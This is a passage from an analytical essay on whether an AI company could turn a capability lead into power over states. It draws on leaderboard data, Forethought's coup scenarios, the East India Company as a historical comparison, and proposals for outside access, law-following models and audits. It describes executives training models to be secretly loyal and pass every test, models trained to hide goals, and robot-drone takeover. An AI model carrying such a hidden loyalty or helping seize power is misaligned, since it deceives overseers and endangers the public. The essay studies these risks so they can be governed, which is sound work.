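OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index of model abilities for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that the top place has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. In late November 2026, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026).

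Countries have not pulled far ahead either. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and almost twelve times as much private investment in 2024, yet gained no durable lead.

Models that anyone can download are also close behind the leading ones. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in the first part of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found the best one 93 days behind on 3 December.

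*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives some reasons why a large lead in AI may not last. Each further improvement costs the leader more, while followers can learn from the leader's models. A well-funded rival may also be able to steal a model. If nobody can prevent such theft, even a very large lead is unlikely to last.

This is good evidence that companies have not been able to turn money or an early start into a lasting advantage. It is weaker evidence against Cotra, because she assumes a lead of only a few months, and Raschka's 93 days are almost exactly the three months in the example above. The rankings also cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in widely used encryption with unreleased models, and the public cannot tell how far ahead those models were. Still, AI has been helping to write AI companies' code for several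 years, and leads have become shorter over that time, while Cotra expects them to become longer later.

### Exclusive access and secret loyalties

A company with much better AI would still need a way to turn it into power over people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several. It starts from the point that even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. AI that could do all these people's jobs would remove this limit on a ruler's power.

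The main worry is that a few people could have exclusive access to the best models. Companies already use new models for months before selling them. Once AI does the research, a company may not need to give most of its own researchers access to the best model either. A chief executive and a handful of colleagues could then direct millions of copies of it to work on cyberattacks, weapons or political strategy.

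When Davidson and his co-authors wrote in April 2025, nobody had to disclose what such internal models could do. California's SB 53 now requires confidential risk summaries about every three months. If research ran ten times faster, two and a half years' worth of progress could happen between summaries.

An executive could also use the company's AI to make later models secretly loyal to the executive. The company would first replace its engineers with AI that follows the executive's orders. The executive would then tell this AI to train the next generation to be secretly loyal, and that generation would train the one after it in the same way. Eventually the army might buy a model that had passed every test but would obey the executive when commanded. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal, but Davidson and his co-authors describe this deception as basic and easy to discover.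 For now, an executive would also need help from technical staff, who might reveal the plan.

In one scenario described by Davidson and his co-authors, a company gains military power without having the army as a customer. It automates its research, then its factories, and builds a workforce of robots. When the government tries to break the company up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of small drones and uses them against military and government leaders. They point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

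The step from better software to military force is the weakest part of the scenario. Factories need land, materials and electricity, and officials can see them going up. *Against racing to AGI* describes the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. A thirty-month lead in software would not supply these weapons. The company could instead hack the army's weapons, but only if the army had already deployed enough that work without soldiers. Either route therefore needs much more automation than exists today, in industry or in the armed forces.

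### What a government could do in time

An AI company's computers, power supply and staff are all on some state's territory. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. A government could occupy them or cut off their electricity. It may not need to do either, since a single letter was enough to take two Claude models offline in June 2026.

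Occupying the data centres would not destroy the models. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run a copy of it, and a copy could fit on an ordinary hard drive. A company that expected a raid could send copies abroad, but a few copies running on a few chips could not replace the millions of copies that had given the company its power. The government would have more trouble if its own defences ran on the same models in the same buildings, because cutting the electricity would also disarm the state.

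Only the state that hosts the company has this protection. Most countries contain few of the leading developers' data centres and none of their headquarters, so they would have to rely on the host government to restrain the company.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that describes itself as closer to work in progress, judges a private company less likely than a government or group of governments to come to dominate the world after building AI that can do almost anything people can. The company's own government would start with far more armed force, could monitor the company, and could seize it as soon as it looked too powerful.

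This works only if officials notice in time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that institutions may not speed up along with AI. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, the six months in which the Pentagon expected to replace Claude would bring as much progress as five years do now. Officials can coerce a company much faster than they can replace its model, as the June withdrawal showed, but they need to know which company to stop and be willing to act on incomplete evidence.

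Seizing the company could also move the danger into the government. Davidson and his co-authors warn that presidents and generals, too, could use advanced AI to take power. A single government project would have no competitor whose models could check its own, and the project's head or the president might end up with the exclusive access that the seizure was meant to prevent.

Employees are another safeguard, since they could refuse to help a chief executive overpower a state, or could warn the government. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Staff clearly have power when a company cannot replace them, although in this case they used it to restore an executive rather than restrain one. They would lose most of that power once AI could do their work.

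### States that weaken without a fight

A state could also lose control gradually, without any company being far ahead. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that freedom survives in a narrow corridor between a state that crushes society and one too weak to govern it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that advanced AI could push a country out of this corridor, toward either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to companies and other groups equipped with AI.

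A government can tax or regulate only what it can measure, and AI makes it much easier to analyse payments, camera footage and records. But companies and individuals can also use AI to set up financial structures that no tax inspector can untangle. Billions of AI agents could also create more activity than any agency could monitor, even if nobody was trying to hide anything.

Better information also does not help an office that cannot act on it. Bullock and colleagues cite a government trial in which a fraud detection system correctly identified fake firms, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

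Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) sketches where this could lead. His small-scale example is New York's taxis, whose share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as passengers switched to apps such as Uber. Private platforms with their own ratings and rules took over much of what a public commission had regulated. In his forecast, the same happens to one public service after another, until by the late 2030s the federal government is little more than a "nexus of competitive contracts". The forecast is speculative, but it doesn't depend on a sudden speed-up in AI or a coup.

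Cotra fears that one company will have the best AI to itself, whereas an absent Leviathan becomes likely when powerful AI spreads to everyone. A policy that spreads AI widely to prevent Cotra's scenario could therefore make an absent Leviathan more likely.

Barnett's paper lists fifteen developments that could take away governments' option to halt AI development. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to keep that option, rates how hard each development would be to undo. He classifies AI companies' influence as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

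These ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, but the difference between influence and dependence is plausible. By influence he mostly means lobbying and propaganda. A new legislature can ignore lobbyists immediately, but it would need much longer to rehire and retrain the staff of a tax office that has run on AI for ten years. The two are hard to separate, though, because Barnett also marks each as making the other worse. A company could use influence that is still reversible to create dependence that is not. He adds that points of no return are not clear, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it.

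### What happened to the East India Company

The East India Company did overpower states in India with its own army, yet the British government managed to take it over.

By 1772 the East India Company was running out of money. Its wars had been expensive, a famine had killed millions of people in Bengal, where it got most of its revenue, and a banking crisis that summer made it hard to borrow. It asked the British government for help. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and took some control in return. A new law created a governor-general for Bengal and made the company's directors show ministers their letters about revenue and war.

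Parliament then gradually increased its control over the company. In 1784 it gave a board of ministers power over the company's political decisions. It usually renewed the company's charter for 20 years at a time and could demand more control at each renewal. It ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and in 1833 it made the company stop trading and govern India on the Crown's behalf. In 1858 the Crown took over the government of India and the company's armies.

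The East India Company's army did not make the company independent, because its charter, shareholders and emergency credit were all in Britain. AI companies similarly depend on their home countries for investors, electricity and courts. The East India Company's army was also a weakness. In 1857, Indian soldiers of its Bengal Army turned on their officers at Meerut, near Delhi, starting a rebellion that Britain sent its own troops to help put down. Davidson and his co-authors worry that an army of machines might never mutiny.

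In one respect, an AI company should be easier to control than the East India Company was. A letter between London and Bengal could take six months in the 1770s, so the company's men could fight a war before ministers heard about it. The US government can reach the head of Anthropic or OpenAI by phone and send officials to the company's offices the same day.

Other differences make the history less reassuring. Parliament took 85 years after its first loan to the East India Company to finish taking it over, and could correct its mistakes along the way. A government facing a sudden speed-up in AI might have less than one year. The East India Company had no weapon that Britain lacked, and it relied on the Royal Navy to protect its sea routes, whereas the company in Cotra's scenario has something its government cannot match. The comparison therefore supports confidence in the host state if AI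 progresses slowly, but is of little use for predicting the outcome of a fast takeoff. States that don't host the company are better compared to the Indian rulers who lost to the East India Company.

### Outside access and AI that obeys the law

Cotra considers trying to keep several companies level with each other, but thinks this would be hard to engineer and would leave them less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell outsiders access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company.

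Outside access to the leading company's best model would reduce that company's advantage. Rivals could use the model in their own research, which would move them down the table above, from a 30-month gap towards a three-month one. Governments could use it for defence, and outsiders could test what it can do instead of guessing.

Attackers could also buy AI abilities that are sold openly, so Davidson and his co-authors would treat each ability differently. They would make help with strategy widely available, give hacking abilities first to the people who secure important systems, and keep weapons research under several government bodies at once. This is safer than open sale, but somebody has to choose who gets access, and the secret lists of "trusted partners" in 2026 showed how little the public might learn about those choices.

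If AI progress were ten times as fast as it is today, a company that had a new model to itself during a 30-day safety review could make as much progress as now takes ten months. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict internal use until the review ended. Even then, a right to buy access would not make customers equal to the company, which would own the computers and could run far more copies than it sold. Cotra's concern about rushed safety work also applies, because companies that share their best tools will be closer competitors.

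A model that obeyed the law would refuse to help its maker hack an army or seize a ministry. But the law is often unclear, especially in a crisis when someone might attempt a coup. American courts reached opposite results on Anthropic's supply-chain risk designation under two similar statutes, and a model could not have waited months for their rulings. Some dangerous acts may also be legal. Davidson and his co-authors give the example of inserting a secret loyalty into an AI system, which a model's rules would have to prohibit separately.

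Governments may not want military models that judge for themselves whether an order is lawful. Such models would refuse more often, and commanders might prefer one that simply obeyed. The appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic counted Claude's built-in refusals as a reason to treat it as a risk. An obedient model would protect the state from the company, but the public would have less protection against unlawful orders from the state.

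Someone outside the company has to check that it complies with both rules. To look for a secret loyalty, Davidson and his co-authors want auditors to see the model's inner workings, its training data, the code and the record of changes to it. They also suggest storing a digital fingerprint of a finished model in several places, so that later tampering could be detected. These checks would not be enough if the auditors' own AI were much weaker than the model they were examining. While the leading companies remain a few months apart, auditors can use one company's model to examine another's. They could no longer do so if one company pulled far ahead, so governments would need to have the audits running before then.
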